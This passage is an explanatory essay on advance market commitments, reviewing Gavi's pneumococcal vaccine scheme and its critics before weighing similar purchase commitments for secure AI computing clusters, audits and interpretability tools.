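The best-known example concerns vaccines against pneumococcus, a major cause of pneumonia in children. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, ran the scheme as follows:

1. An independent committee checked whether a vaccine met a published standard.
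2. The manufacturer committed to supplying a number of doses each year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose.
3. In return, it received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to its share of the 200 million doses the scheme aimed to supply each year.
4. Donors paid that share as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of its supply.

A company that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, could earn $375 million from the fund. It got the money only as it delivered doses, and still had to sell the rest at the lower price.

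Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that more than 150 million children received the vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The estimate includes any children who would have got a vaccine without the commitment. In 2020 a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, agreed to supply doses at $2 each. Gavi (2020) announced that the scheme had "achieved everything it set out to do".

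The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières disagreed. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that other manufacturers were already developing theirs, so the scheme did little to speed up research. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline received 82% of the money but did not disclose their costs, so the scheme's designers could not judge whether $3.50 was a fair price. Payments above cost were also the main weakness of the HFC-23 credits.

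MSF accepts that the scheme increased manufacturers' capacity and vaccine supply, though there were shortages between 2012 and 2014. The two accounts are compatible if the money mainly got an existing kind of vaccine to more children. Kremer and colleagues find that the best design for a commitment depends heavily on how far along the product's development is. A funder of AI safety would therefore have to decide whether it wanted companies to use an existing safeguard or someone to invent a new one.

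One writer suggests using such commitments for secure computing clusters, audit services and tools for examining the inner workings of a model. For secure computing, donors might commit $200 million and top up the price by $1 per chip-hour for the first 200 million chip-hours. That would cover about 23,000 chips running for a year. As with the vaccines, the supplier would have to keep selling at a capped price afterwards.

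The contract would need a security test, such as a team of hired hackers trying and failing to steal a model within three months. It would also need judges whom neither the supplier nor the donors could replace after an unwelcome verdict. And it would have to define what counts as using the secure chips, or a developer could run minor jobs on them and keep its most powerful model elsewhere.

The standard would be harder to set in advance than it was for a vaccine, because AI is making hackers more capable and a cluster that passes the test today might be easy to break into two years later. But if the judges can tighten the test at any time, the supplier can't be sure of getting paid and the hold-up problem returns. Donors could pay in full for a cluster that passes today's test, and set aside a separate sum for one that passes a harder test later.

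Demand is also less certain than it was for the pneumococcal vaccine, which poorer countries wanted but couldn't afford. Frontier companies can afford secure computing but may not want the inconvenience. If no company uses the cluster, the donors keep their money, but nobody is safer. The Counterfactual argues that every technical advance in safety is effectively optional without legislation, and proposes spending billions on media and political campaigns before funding any prizes. A law requiring companies to protect their models to a set standard would create demand, and a purchase commitment could then help lower the cost of complying.
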